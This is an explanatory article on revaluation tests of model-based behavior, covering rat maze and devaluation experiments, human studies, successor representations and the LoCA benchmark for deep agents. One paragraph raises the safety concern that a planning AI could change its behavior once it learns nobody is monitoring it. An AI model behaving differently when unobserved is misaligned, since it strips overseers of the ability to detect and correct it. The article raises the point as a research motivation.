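# Reward revaluation and local-change tests for model-based behavior in deep agents

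## What revaluation tests are and where they come from

A revaluation test is an experiment that checks whether a learner, such as a rat, a person or a computer program, uses new information about one part of its world when making choices in another part. The learner first masters a task. The experimenter then changes one thing, most often the value of an outcome, and lets the learner discover the change without making the earlier choices that lead to that outcome. Finally, the learner faces those earlier choices again. A learner that foresees where its actions lead should choose differently on the first try, while one that only remembers which actions were rewarded should repeat its old choices until it has experienced the worse result that they now lead to.

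Psychologists developed revaluation tests in experiments on rats from 1930 to the early 1980s. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards, have since applied them to deep agents, programs that choose actions using a neural network with many layers.

### A small maze and its vocabulary

Take a maze with a junction at the start and two rooms. Left from the junction leads to room L, where one more step yields food worth 10. Right leads to room R, where one more step yields food worth 6. Each position in the maze is a *state*, each move is an *action*, and the number attached to the food is the *reward*. Most agents count later rewards for less, and the *discount factor*, written γ and lying between 0 and 1, fixes how much less: every step of delay multiplies a reward by γ. The total from some moment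 onward is the *return*:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

With γ at 0.9, going left from the junction returns 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, and going right returns 5.4.

An agent's *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state. A *value function* gives the expected return from each state if the agent follows a certain policy. For example, the junction has value 9 under the policy "always go left". Many agents store a separate value, Q(s, a), for each action a in each state s.

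*Model-free learning* means learning values or a policy directly from experienced rewards, without learning to predict what actions lead to. The best-known example, Q-learning, corrects one entry of its table after every step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the state the agent has just entered, the maximum is over the actions a′ available there, and α sets the size of the correction. After enough runs the table holds 9 for left and 5.4 for right, but it does not record that left leads to room L. Some other model-free methods do not use values. The textbook chapter *Policy Gradient Methods* describes REINFORCE, which shifts the policy toward each action the agent took in proportion to the return that followed, and divides by the action's current probability so that actions are not favored just because they are taken often.

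An agent can instead learn a *world model*, which predicts the next state and reward for a given state and action. It then does *planning*: it computes values or actions by evaluating predicted consequences, either when it acts or in the background between actions.

The experimenter now reduces the value of the food in room L to 1 and puts the agent directly into that room a few times. The table entry for room L falls to 1. The entry for going left at the junction stays at 9, because Q-learning corrects an entry only when it processes a step taken from that state, and the agent has taken no step from the junction since the change. Back at the start, the agent still goes left. An agent that plans with an up-to-date world model computes 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 for left, compares it with 5.4 for right, and goes right on its first attempt.

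This is *reward revaluation*: the value of an outcome changes but the routes to it do not. *Devaluation* is the case where the value falls. Choices count as *model-based behavior* if they reflect new information about rewards or dynamics even in places the agent has not revisited. The term does not specify the mechanism, and even in this small maze more than one mechanism can produce the behavior. Deep agents usually keep a *replay buffer*, a store of past transitions that they keep learning from. Old records of food worth 10 in room L will slow the correction there, but an old record of the step from the junction into room L lets even Q-learning update the junction with the room's new, lower value before the agent returns to the junction. An agent can also get this case right with a successor representation, a table of expected future visits to each state that it multiplies with the current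 rewards.

### Rats that learned a maze without food

The experiments grew out of a dispute about what a rat learns when it gets better at a maze. Stimulus-response theories held that practice strengthens connections between what the animal senses and what it does. As *Goals and Habits in the Brain* recounts, the favored analogy among proponents was a telephone switchboard that connects incoming signals to outgoing ones. The psychologist Edward Tolman thought this account was far too simple.

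In 1930 Tolman and C. H. Honzik ran three groups of hungry rats, one trial a day, through a maze of fourteen T-shaped units. The first group found food in the goal box every day, the second never did, and the third found it only from day 11 onward. Macmillan's textbook figure *Latent learning of a maze* shows that on day 12, after a single rewarded trial, the third group did as well as the first. Ormrod (2008) adds that the third group went on to surpass the first. If reward stamps in the correct turns, the third group should have started improving on day 11 and caught up slowly. Instead, the rats had already learned the layout without food, which psychologists call latent learning, and one meal changed how they ran the whole maze.

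The result is better supported than some of the conclusions textbooks draw from it. Jensen (2006), in *Behaviorism, latent learning, and cognitive maps*, reviewed 48 introductory textbooks and objected to the standard lesson that the experiments prove learning needs no reinforcement and that a "cognitive map" is the only possible explanation. In Ormrod's account, both unfed groups improved somewhat before any food appeared, so something other than food, perhaps just getting out of the maze, may have rewarded them. Also, on day 11 the rats passed through all the choice points on their way to the food, so they did not learn about the food separately from making those choices. One rewarded run seems too little for reinforcement alone to teach the rats fourteen turns, but the experiment cannot rule out that it helped.

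Tolman's stronger evidence for maps has held up less well. In a later experiment, he and two colleagues blocked a familiar indirect route to food and offered rats a sunburst of new paths. The rats preferred the path that led straight to the food. The meta-analysis *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on* finds that this result replicates poorly and that there is little evidence for such shortcuts.

### Making the food bad

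In 1981, Adams and Dickinson at Cambridge achieved a cleaner separation in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, which reported two experiments on hungry rats. They trained the rats to press a lever for food pellets and also exposed them to another food. They then turned the rats against the lever's pellets by letting them eat some and injecting them with lithium chloride, which makes rats ill. Over several pairings, the rats ate fewer and fewer pellets. Rats in a comparison group also fell ill, but not in connection with those pellets. When the researchers returned the lever, the rats with the aversion pressed it less than the comparison group, although pressing had never made them ill.

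During that last test the lever delivered nothing. Psychologists call such an unrewarded test *extinction*, because responding gradually dies out. The pellets have to be withheld because otherwise a rat with no expectation at all could press out of habit, taste the now disgusting pellet, and press less from then on. This trial and error would look like foresight to an observer. Since every animal slows down in an unrewarded test, experimenters can draw conclusions only by comparing groups.

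*Stimulus control of habits* shows how a rewarded test can mislead. Rats learned which of two levers to press for each of two signals. Some then received lithium chloride, which sharply reduced their consumption of the sucrose pellets, while a control group received harmless salt injections. In extinction, when pressing earned no pellets, the devaluation had no detectable effect on lever pressing. When the pellets were restored, the averted rats pressed less than the controls. The rewarded test alone would have led readers to conclude that the rats were taking the pellet's value into account when they pressed.

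A second problem is that the subject may not have taken in the change. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, trained sixteen thirsty rats to press a lever and then pull a chain for a drink. After one session with sugar solution as the reward, eight rats received lithium chloride at once and eight received it six hours later, too late for the taste to become aversive. In extinction the next day, the first eight cut back on the second action, the one next to the drink, but performed the first action as often as the other eight did. When sugar solution later followed the two actions again, both groups began at a similar rate, but the first eight soon reduced both actions.

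A second experiment suggested that the earlier action was more than a habit, although the extinction result alone would suggest otherwise. All the rats got the immediate injection, and half of them then tasted the sugar again before the test. That half did perform the earlier action less. Balleine and colleagues interpreted this to mean that a rat has to experience the sugar as nasty before the sugar's new value can guide an action further back in the chain. Robert Rescorla had found devaluation effects in rats without a second tasting, but his apparatus let them reach the food without pushing a panel first, so the action he measured may have been the last one before the food. Either way, a subject can fail a revaluation test because it never properly learned the new value, even if it would have been able to use it.

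### When long training makes a habit

Adams reported in 1982 that the amount of training matters, because rats trained for a long time could keep pressing a lever at the same rate even after the food had lost its value. Psychologists came to call responding goal-directed if it changes with the outcome's value and habitual if it doesn't. Many computational accounts identify goal-directed responding with planning on a model and habitual responding with model-free values.

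The overtraining effect has not been reliable. Rescorla and Colwill (1985) reported the opposite in *Instrumental responding remains sensitive to reinforcer devaluation after extensive training*. Garr and Delamater (2019) found that rats performing a chain of actions were still goal-directed after 60 days of training. Other laboratories have found the effect in animals, so it probably depends on details of the schedule and the task.

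The evidence that overtraining produces habits is weaker in people. Tricomi and colleagues reported the one prominent success. Their participants trained for one or three days to press keys for M&Ms or Fritos, then ate one of the two snacks until they were sick of it. Afterward, the one-day group pressed less for that snack, but the three-day group did not. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits: Five Failures in Experimental Habit Induction* includes two failed attempts to repeat this result. *Investigating habits in humans with a symmetrical outcome-revaluation task* also found no effect of repetition on habitual responding, although participants who had practiced more said that their responses felt more automatic. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* reports three preregistered experiments in which three days of overtraining did not produce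 a habit. These experiments changed how pressing affected the chance of a reward, but not the reward's value.

Two later teams, Pool and colleagues and Gera and colleagues, repeated Tricomi's design and again saw no difference between short and long training. Most of their participants in both groups failed to adjust to the devaluation, so they concluded that a single day of the task was enough to create habits. *The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2026) suggests instead that many of those people still wanted the snack, because they knew that nobody would make them eat it on the spot and that they could save it for later. The team therefore replaced food with money and devalued one of two outcomes by making it cost the participant money. Of 107 people, 55 trained for one day and 52 for three. Training length again made no difference, but now most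 participants adjusted. People were more likely not to adjust if the devaluation had worked less well on them, and the team found the same relation when it reanalyzed the two earlier datasets.

That reanalysis was not preregistered, and the team had wrongly predicted that all participants would fall into a single goal-directed cluster. The data split into two clusters. Still, the explanation is simpler than one based on instant habits, and it fits the lesson from the experiment in which the sugar was tasted twice. Experimenters have to check that each subject has registered the change before they interpret unchanged behavior.

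### The common logic, and why it moved to deep agents

Underneath the levers and the snacks all these tests share one plan:

1. Let the subject learn the task until its choices are stable.
2. Change one part of the world, and let the subject experience that part only, out of sight of the earlier choices that lead to it.
3. Put the subject back at the earlier choices and record what it does before it can relearn from new outcomes there.

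Step 2 is easier with an artificial agent than with a rat, because the experimenter can place the agent wherever the change is. Step 3 is also easier, because the experimenter can switch off learning during the test instead of testing in extinction.

These tests are useful even when an agent's code is open to inspection, because the code only shows which parts the agent has. An agent may contain a world model and still choose mostly by a policy fitted to the old rewards, or its model may be wrong in just the places where the change matters. A network trained by a model-free method might also learn to compute something like a plan, even though nobody built in a planning component. Good scores do not show whether an agent plans, either. In the maze above, the table of stored values and the planner both go left every time and collect the maximum reward until the food in room L changes.

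AI safety researchers care about the difference because a system that plans internally can reach its objective by routes it never took in training, so its behavior in training is a weaker guide to what it will do next. It may also change its behavior as soon as it learns something new about its situation, such as that nobody is monitoring it, with no retraining beforehand to serve as a warning.

*The LoCA Regret* (2020) found that MuZero, an agent that learns a model and searches with it, adapted less well than its benchmark scores might suggest. MuZero had set the state of the art on Atari video games for learning a single task from little experience. On Mountain Car, a far simpler task in which a weak car has to get up a hill, it adapted to a local change much better than a standard model-free method but still fell well short of ideal model-based behavior. The paper therefore argues for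 measuring adaptation separately and proposes the Local Change Adaptation (LoCA) setup, a pair of tasks that differ only near one goal but require different choices almost everywhere.

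## Choosing what to change: rewards, dynamics or the best policy

When the food in a maze loses its value, only a reward changes. An experimenter can instead change where actions lead, or which action is best at a later step. Some learners adapt at once to one of these changes and not at all to another, so an agent may pass a test that uses only one kind of change without planning.

### Two sequences

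An example task has six states and no discounting (γ = 1). State 1 leads to state 3, which leads to state 5, where the reward is 10. State 2 leads to state 4, which leads to state 6, where the reward is 1. The learner repeats both sequences until it values state 1 at 10 and state 2 at 1. The experimenter then makes a change and restarts the learner several times from states 3 and 4, never from 1 or 2. Finally, the learner chooses between states 1 and 2.

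In reward revaluation, the experimenter swaps the rewards, so that state 5 gives a reward of 1 and state 6 gives 10. In *transition revaluation*, the rewards stay the same but actions lead to different states, so that state 3 leads to state 6 and state 4 leads to state 5. After either change, state 1 is worth 1 and state 2 is worth 10, so the learner should switch to state 2.

A *temporal-difference* (TD) learner corrects the value of each state toward the reward there plus the value of the state that follows:

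V(s) ← V(s) + α [R(s) + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Q-learning applies the same idea to actions. During the restarts, V(3) falls to 1 and V(4) rises to 10, whichever change the experimenter made. V(1) stays at 10 and V(2) stays at 1 because the learner takes no step from either state, so the learner chooses state 1 and fails both tests.

A full planner uses its world model to evaluate paths. After the rewards change, it computes a reward of 1 for the path 1 to 3 to 5. After the transitions change, it also computes a reward of 1 for the path 1 to 3 to 6. It computes 10 for state 2 in both cases, and it passes.

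A third learner uses the TD rule but also replays old transitions between real steps. The classic version is Richard Sutton's Dyna architecture, which can draw these transitions from a memory of past steps or from a learned model. As with the replay buffer in the maze, replaying the old step from 1 to 3 after either change moves V(1) toward V(3), which is now 1. V(2) moves toward 10 in the same way. This learner passes both tests, although it doesn't look ahead when it chooses.

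Outdated records can prevent this correction as well as slow it. Suppose a share p of the records the learner replays for the changed part of the task date from after the change. V(1) then settles around 10 − 9p and V(2) around 1 + 9p, for either kind of change, so the learner picks state 2 only if more than half of those records are new. With a long history and few restarts, it can fail even though it has the mechanism needed to make the correction.

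### The successor representation

A fourth kind of learner uses the successor representation (SR), which Peter Dayan proposed in 1993. Its table of expected future visits, M, discounts later visits and describes a single policy:

M(s, s′) = E[ Σ γᵗ · 1(sₜ = s′) | s₀ = s ]

The sum runs over time steps t = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and 1(sₜ = s′) equals 1 if the learner is in state s′ at step t and 0 otherwise. In the example, before any change, the row of M for state 1 has a 1 under states 1, 3 and 5 and a 0 under the others. The row for state 2 has a 1 under states 2, 4 and 6.

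Values follow from M by one multiplication. Let T be the matrix of one-step transition probabilities under the current policy, and R the list of rewards in each state. *Reward Bases* derives the formula by writing out the definition of value and moving the brackets:

V = R + γTR + γ²T²R + … = (I + γT + γ²T² + …)R = MR

I is the identity matrix, which counts the visit to the starting state. After reward revaluation, M is still correct, and the SR learner's new entries in R are 1 for state 5 and 10 for state 6. Multiplying gives V(1) = 0 + 0 + 1 = 1 and V(2) = 10. The learner switches immediately, without revisiting state 1 or 2 or tracing any path from them.

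The learner can acquire M with a version of the TD rule, as Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017) set out in *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*. After each step from s to s′, it corrects the whole row for s:

M(s, ·) ← M(s, ·) + α [1ₛ + γM(s′, ·) − M(s, ·)]

Here 1ₛ is a row with a 1 under s and a 0 everywhere else. Suppose each row starts with a 1 for its own state only and α is 1. On the first pass through 1, 3 and 5, row 1 gains state 3, and then row 3 gains state 5. Row 1 gains state 5 only on the second pass, when it copies from the updated row 3. Information about distant states moves back one step at a time, as values do in ordinary TD learning.

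This is why the SR learner fails transition revaluation. When it restarts from state 3 and arrives in state 6, it corrects row 3. Row 1 still predicts a visit to state 5, because none of the new steps started from state 1. The rewards haven't changed, so V(1) is still 10, V(2) is still 1, and the learner makes the wrong choice.

Giallanza, Campbell and Cohen (2024), in *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control*, say that an SR learner has to experience the full new sequence of 1, 3 and 6 before it can adapt. With the update rule above, it needs less than that, because a single step from 1 to 3 starts to repair row 1 once row 3 is right. Letting the agent pass through state 1 even briefly between the change and the test therefore weakens the test.

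The values after each change, assuming that the replaying learner draws only accurate records, are:

| Learner | V(1) and V(2) after reward revaluation | V(1) and V(2) after transition revaluation |
|---|---|---|
| TD | 10 and 1 (fails) | 10 and 1 (fails) |
| SR | 1 and 10 (passes) | 10 and 1 (fails) |
| Replay of old transitions | 1 and 10 (passes) | 1 and 10 (passes) |
| Full planner | 1 and 10 (passes) | 1 and 10 (passes) |

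The SR is practical because it computes a value with one multiplication, while a planner has to work through many steps. But it has to store a large table, with 10,000 entries for a task with 100 states. It is not yet known whether people who behave like SR learners build this table by the TD rule. *Trial-by-trial learning of successor representations in human behavior* points out that researchers have often assumed they do without knowing how people acquire it.

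### When a later choice should change

The two sequences involve no choices after the first, so they don't reveal another weakness of the SR. M describes future visits under one policy, and a new reward can make a different policy best. *Policy revaluation* tests for this weakness with a change at one place that makes a different choice best at a later step. Values computed under the old policy are then misleading.

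Suppose a learner can go left to room A or right to room B. Room B gives a reward of 6. Room A has a red box with a reward of 2 and a blue box with no reward, and the learner can open only one of them. After some practice, the learner goes right, and on the rare occasions when it is in room A, it opens the red box. The experimenter then raises the blue box's reward to 12 and places the learner directly at that box a few times.

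A planner values room A at 12, the larger of 2 and 12, and goes left. The SR learner has also learned that the blue box gives a reward of 12. But its table predicts no visits to that box from room A, so it multiplies 12 by 0, values the room at 2 and keeps going right. If it started inside room A, it could compare the two boxes directly and choose blue. The failure appears only at the earlier choice, so the experimenter has to test there.

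A replaying learner passes if it updates room A with the value of the best available action, as Q-learning does, and its memory contains a step to the blue box. If it instead averages over the actions it used to take, its value for room A still reflects the old policy, as the SR learner's does.

The outcome also depends on how often the SR learner opened the blue box during training. If it had done so 10% of the time, it would value room A at 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 12 = 3 and still go right. If it had picked boxes at random, it would value the room at 7 and go left, passing the test without having worked out that it should now always open the blue box. To detect SR learners with policy revaluation, experimenters should therefore train them until they rarely take the branch that is about to become valuable.

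### The learners in simulated mazes

Russek and colleagues checked this reasoning in simulated mazes on a 10-by-10 grid, running each algorithm 500 times on each task. They tested three changes:

- For reward revaluation, the agent explored for 25,000 steps without reward. The experimenters then put a reward of 10 at one location and had the agent collect it there 20 times, without ever walking to it.
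- For transition revaluation, the agent explored for 10,000 steps and made five trips from the start to a reward. The experimenters then built a wall across its route and had it try the blocked step 40 times from the neighboring square.
- For policy revaluation, the agent first learned to reach a reward of 10 and made 20 trips to it from two alternating starts. The experimenters then put a reward of 20 in a part of the maze that the agent had learned to avoid, and had it collect that reward 20 times on the spot.

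After each change, the team checked whether the agent's values favored the new best route from the starting square. The SR learner passed reward revaluation but failed the other two tests. A TD learner failed all three, even though the team let it look one step ahead when choosing. One step of lookahead doesn't help if the values of the neighboring squares are also out of date.

The team also built two improved SR learners. One learns the one-step transitions, T, and rebuilds M from them before each decision instead of storing it, using M = (I − γT)⁻¹. This learner took the detour around the wall, because the blocked step changed T and so changed every row of M that depended on that step. It failed policy revaluation, because T still reflected the turns the agent had always made. So an agent can adapt to changed rewards and changed transitions, which researchers usually treat as signs of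 planning, while still evaluating everything under an old policy.

The other, SR-Dyna, replays stored transitions to correct its table, assuming each time that the agent will take the best next action. It passed policy revaluation with 10,000 replayed samples, and with enough replay it also passed the other two tests. An ordinary Dyna agent, which replays transitions to correct values directly, passed all three tests with enough replay. With too little, it failed all three, while SR-Dyna still passed reward revaluation. None of the three changes can distinguish an agent that has replayed enough from a full planner, so an experimenter who wants to tell them apart has to limit the replay between the change and the test.

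Russek and colleagues varied the settings of each algorithm. Some settings made an algorithm fail a test it could pass, but none made an algorithm pass a test it had failed in the main simulations. A pass can therefore rule out whole classes of learner, provided the test kept the learner away from the earlier states. Failing rules out much less, because a planner that learns too slowly can also fail.

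### What people do

Momennejad, Russek and colleagues (2017) gave people the two-sequence test in *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning*. Participants first saw two three-stimulus sequences, each followed by a different reward. They then saw only the later part of each sequence, with either the rewards or the final stimuli swapped. At the end, they said which of the two starting stimuli they preferred.

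People changed their preference far more often than chance after either the rewards or the transitions changed, but far less often than a perfect planner would. Giallanza and colleagues report that people did slightly better when the rewards had changed than when the transitions had. In Russek and colleagues' account of the same research, people also did worse after policy revaluation than after reward revaluation.

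The existence of the gap matters more than its size, because people who sometimes planned and otherwise relied on stored TD values should have done equally well in both conditions. Planning solves both and stored values solve neither. Momennejad and colleagues instead proposed a mix of planning and SR, which explains the gap. On its own, though, that mix predicts nearly perfect scores after reward revaluation, because planning and SR both solve it. People's scores were well short of perfect, so the explanation must also include forgetting, inattention or some reliance on stored values.

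A planner that learns new rewards faster than new transitions could also produce this gap. In the two-sequence example, suppose the planner restarts three times from each middle state, and each time moves its reward estimates halfway to what it observes but its transition estimates only a fifth of the way. After reward revaluation, it values state 1 at about 2.1 and state 2 at about 8.9, so it switches to state 2. After transition revaluation, it gives the new transitions a probability of only 0.49. It then values state 1 at 5.6 and state 2 at 5.4, so it fails to switch. An experimenter can test for this by checking, just before the final choice, what the subject expects to follow states 3 and 4.

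Giallanza and colleagues explain the human results without an SR table, using a neural network with a memory of individual experiences. Each new stimulus, together with a running summary of recent events, is used to retrieve similar past experiences, and the network predicts outcomes from a weighted average of them. They report that the model accounts for human performance on this task and for findings about how people divide experience into events and learn categories.

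Evidence from other tasks is mixed. Russek and colleagues cite a study by Simon and Daw in which people navigated a changing maze. The basic SR learner fitted their choices worse than ordinary planning did. They also cite work showing that people did better on a task much like policy revaluation when they had extra time before deciding, as expected if they used the time to replay or plan.

### A larger test with drinkers

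In *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts*, Musial, Hall-McMaster and colleagues (2026) ran a preregistered online version with 520 people, half of them high-risk drinkers. Each person looked for either drinks in a virtual bar or cash in a virtual apartment. The environment had ten states and four routes from the start. Participants first made 24 trips from the start to learn the best route, and the team excluded anyone who didn't favor it by the end. They then made nine trips from the middle of the environment, which exposed them to a change. Finally, they made five test trips from the start, each ending before they could see the outcome.

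The team added two conditions. In a control condition, a reward changed but the best route stayed the same. People who switch routes there do so for some reason other than a change in the best route, so experimenters can subtract their switching rate from the rates in the other conditions. In what the team calls goal-state revaluation, a new reward appeared in a previously empty state on the way to a small reward. A standard SR learner can adapt because it passed through that state during training. A learner that tracks only visits to places where it had previously found rewards should struggle. *Rigid reduced successor representation as a potential mechanism for addiction* (Shimomura, Kato and Morita, 2021) proposes such a reduced SR, with a table that no longer updates, to explain why people find it hard to give up a long-standing habit.

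Musial and colleagues simulated the candidate learners in their task under 25 combinations of learning rate and discount factor. The SR learners often didn't prefer the best route by the end of training, so the team kept only the runs in which they did. Even in those runs, the expected pattern of better adaptation to changed rewards than to changed transitions or policies appeared only when the learners discounted later rewards heavily. With weak discounting, the SR learners failed every kind of revaluation. Experimenters should simulate candidate learners in the exact task they plan to use, since a pattern that holds in a toy example can disappear in a larger one.

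Standard planning and TD learning did not produce the SR pattern under any settings, and they could not account for the human data, even in combination. The team concluded that people probably use something like an SR computed under a random policy, possibly in a reduced form. This kind of SR gives some weight to every branch, so it can sometimes pass policy revaluation, as in the two-box example. The team had predicted that a planner with different learning rates for rewards and transitions would not explain the behavior of low-risk drinkers in the apartment, but a planner that learned faster about rewards remained a possible explanation of people's choices.

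The predictions about addiction also failed. High-risk drinkers did not rely on the SR-like strategy more than low-risk drinkers did. Both groups seemed to rely less on it and more on model-free learning in the bar than in the apartment. The same person may therefore look like a different kind of learner in a different setting, which is a reason not to generalize from a single environment.

An agent's earlier behavior can have a similar effect. Menezes, Zeng and Cheng (2026), in *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations*, trained deep networks to predict future visits in an open grid and in a copy of Tolman's 14-unit maze. The agents explored for 50 trials without reward and then had 50 trials with a reward at the goal. Agents whose exploration trials had ended at the future goal learned faster than agents that had wandered, ended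 their trials elsewhere or not explored. In earlier experiments, rats also learned faster after exploring toward the future goal.

These agents were all of the same type and used the same learning rule, and their scores differed because they had explored differently. The experiment also measured how quickly they learned, not whether they changed course on the first try. After the reward appeared, the agents kept starting from the usual place, and they replayed stored transitions throughout. Faster learning under those conditions shows that the earlier exploration was useful, but it does not count as passing a revaluation test.

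### Blocked paths and shortcuts

Changes to the dynamics raise another problem, because a learner may never notice them. Sutton illustrated this by testing versions of Dyna in two mazes. In the blocking maze, the agent learned a short path to the goal, and Sutton then closed that path and opened a longer one on the other side of a barrier. In the shortcut maze, the agent learned a long path, and Sutton then opened a shorter one without closing the old path.

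The blocked path produces an error signal because the agent expects to move forward but stays where it is. The agent corrects its model, and replay or planning then spreads the effects of that correction to the rest of the maze. The shortcut produces no error signal, because everything along the old path still happens as predicted. The basic Dyna agent kept using the long path because it never explored the new opening. It could have calculated a better route if its model had contained that opening.

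Sutton's remedy was to reward the agent, during planning only, for trying actions it hadn't tried recently. If an action last yielded reward r and the agent hasn't taken it for τ steps, planning treats the reward as r + κ√τ, where κ is a small constant. The longer the agent stays away from part of the maze, the more planning favors going there. An agent with this bonus explored more and found the shortcut. Its planning method was otherwise unchanged, so the earlier agent had failed because it explored too little.

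Agents can also miss changes in reward. An agent will notice if the reward on its usual route drops, but not if the reward rises somewhere it never goes. Revaluation tests avoid this problem by placing the agent where the change is. To test a shortcut, the experimenter starts the agent next to the new opening, lets it pass through several times, and only then returns it to the original starting point.

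The blocking maze is not a clean test of planning either if the agent discovers the wall by walking from the start. Russek and colleagues make this objection to many detour experiments on animals. The animals reached the blockade along their usual route, so they could learn directly that the earlier parts of the route no longer led to the later parts, and an SR learner can solve the problem that way. Experiments in which animals find a shortcut along a preferred path are somewhat cleaner, but the animals may have been exploring or may have seen the goal.

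Contingency degradation, in which an experimenter gives free rewards so that reward depends less on pressing a lever, has the same flaw. The subject experiences the new arrangement while pressing, so even a simple model-free learner can adjust. Contingency degradation is not a form of transition revaluation, although researchers often present it as one.

The table below shows what each learner does at its first choice after a change. The entries hold if the learner's policy had settled before the change and any replay is plentiful, draws mostly on accurate records and uses the best next action. For the first three rows, the learner must also have registered the change. The learners in the last row have no exploration bonus.

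| Change | TD | SR | SR rebuilt from one-step transitions | Replay of old transitions | Full planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward revaluation | Fails | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Transition revaluation, including a blocked path | Fails | Fails | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Policy revaluation | Fails | Fails | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| New shortcut that the learner has not come across | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |

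## Building a local-change test and scoring it

The LoCA setup from *The LoCA Regret* uses two goals and a one-way passage to keep an agent away from its earlier choices while it learns about a change. Later researchers kept this environment but replaced most of the scoring.

### Two goals and a one-way passage

The environment has two goals, T1 and T2, at opposite ends. Reaching either one ends the *episode*, a single run from a starting position. In task A, T1 gives a reward of 4 and T2 gives 2. In task B, T1 gives only 1 and T2 still gives 2. All other steps give no reward, and each action has the same effect in both tasks. The best policy heads for T1 from almost everywhere in task A, and for T2 in task B.

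The *T1-zone* surrounds T1. An agent can enter it but can leave only by ending the episode. If the experimenter starts the agent inside the zone, the agent learns only about T1's new reward. Without this one-way boundary, the agent could leave and re-enter, and ordinary model-free learning would spread the lower value outward one step at a time.

The reward values also matter. T1 still gives 1 in task B, so an agent inside the zone has a reason to keep going to T1 and keeps sampling the new reward. T2's reward never changes, so the agent has to remember it through a long period without seeing T2.

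The setup changes only a reward, but it is also a policy revaluation, so an agent with a successor representation (SR) fails the test after settling into the best policy for task A. Halfway between the goals, its SR table predicts that it will end up at T1 even if it first steps toward T2. After the change, the agent therefore values both directions by T1's reward of 1 and still prefers the direct way to T1. It would choose T2 only from a position right next to T2.

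### Why the discount factor must be close to 1

In both tasks, the better goal gives twice the reward of the other one. An agent should accept a longer walk to the better goal until discounting has cut the larger reward in half. The number of extra steps n at which the two goals are equally good follows from

2γⁿ = 1, so n = ln 2 / (−ln γ)

The grid experiments in *The LoCA Regret* used γ = 0.97, which gives a limit of 0.693 / 0.0305, or about 22.8 steps. With γ = 0.9, the limit is 6.6 steps.

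Consider a corridor of 25 cells with a goal at each end. From the cell next to one goal, the other goal is 22 steps farther away. With γ = 0.97, the better goal is therefore the right choice from all 23 cells in between (ignoring the T1-zone), so the right choice switches from T1 to T2 when the task changes. With γ = 0.9, it switches in only the middle 7 cells. From the other 16, the agent should go to the nearer goal in both tasks, so an agent that had learned nothing about the change would still behave correctly there.

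### Three phases

The original experiment has three phases:

1. The agent trains on task A from starting positions all over the environment until its model, values and policy stop changing.
2. The reward at T1 drops, and the agent trains on task B. Every episode starts inside the T1-zone.
3. The agent continues on task B from starting positions that let it explore the whole environment.

The varied starts in phase 1 ensure that the agent learns about both T1 and T2, so that a later failure does not simply reflect poor exploration. In the Mountain Car version, the MuZero agent struggled to reach T2, so the team drew half of the starting positions from a small region around it. Training until nothing changes also removes the effects of the agent's initial values and a low learning rate. Phase 2 gives the agent time to register the new reward.

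In the original version, the experimenter evaluates the agent only in phase 3, starting before it has trained there. At regular intervals, the experimenter pauses training, switches off random exploration and runs several episodes from positions roughly midway between the goals. The agent's weights, model and replay buffer stay fixed during these episodes. An agent that worked out the consequences of T1's lower reward during phase 2 goes to T2 at the first evaluation.

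### From a success rate to a regret

The *top-terminal fraction*, f, is the share of evaluation episodes in which the agent reaches T2 within a set number of steps. On the grid, the team ran 10 episodes per evaluation and allowed 40 steps in each. The *LoCA regret* adds up the failures over phase 3:

LoCA regret = Σ (1 − fᵢ) · Δ

Here fᵢ is the fraction at evaluation i, and Δ is the number of training steps between evaluations. Suppose an agent scores 0, 0.5, 0.8 and then 1 at every later evaluation, with 1,000 training steps between evaluations. Its regret is 1,000 + 500 + 200 + 0 = 1,700. An agent that failed every time for 1,700 steps and then succeeded every time would have the same regret. An agent that adapted fully in phase 2 has a regret of 0. If an agent never reaches a fraction of 1, the sum is infinite, and the experimenter has to stop counting at some fixed point.

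### What the tabular agents scored

The first experiments used a 25-by-4 grid, small enough for agents to store everything in tables. Two of the agents were model-free. One used Q-learning, and the other used a related method called Sarsa(0.95). After each step, Sarsa(0.95) also corrects the values of earlier steps, with smaller corrections for steps further back.

The model-based agents learned a table of transitions and rewards. One ran *value iteration* at every step, recalculating the value of every state from its model until the values stopped changing. A weaker planner recalculated only the value of the state it was in. Some versions had a handicap, either a tenth of the usual learning rate or an irrelevant random feature that multiplied the number of states the agent had to tell apart.

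The table gives regrets in thousands, averaged over 10 runs. The "from scratch" regret is for agents that learned task B without phases 1 and 2.

| Agent | Regret from scratch | LoCA regret | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 68.25 | 39.52 | 1.00 |
| Sarsa(0.95) | 30.09 | 14.92 | 1.17 |
| Sarsa(0.95), a tenth of the learning rate | 283.95 | 134.82 | 1.22 |
| Sarsa(0.95), 2 times the states | 56.80 | 26.30 | 1.25 |
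| Value iteration | 7.29 | 0 | ∞ |
| Value iteration, a tenth of the learning rate | 78.79 | 0 | ∞ |
| Value iteration, 5 times the states | 32.98 | 0 | ∞ |
| Weak planning | 10.25 | 1.72 | 3.45 |
| Weak planning, a tenth of the learning rate | 84.83 | 1.87 | 26.27 |
| Weak planning, 10 times the states | 85.61 | 15.67 | 3.16 |

Value iteration had a LoCA regret of 0 in all three versions. A low learning rate made it learn far more slowly from scratch, but phases 1 and 2 lasted long enough for its model to become accurate. More time in phase 2 would not have helped the model-free agents, because training inside the zone leaves their values outside it unchanged.

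Ordinary learning curves would not have shown this difference. When learning from scratch, Sarsa(0.95) and value iteration with five times the states performed about equally well, with regrets of 30.09 and 32.98, but their LoCA regrets were 14.92 and 0.

The weak planner had an accurate model at the end of phase 2 but had updated its values only inside the zone. It had to walk through the rest of the grid in phase 3 to correct the values there, which took little training because the model was already accurate.

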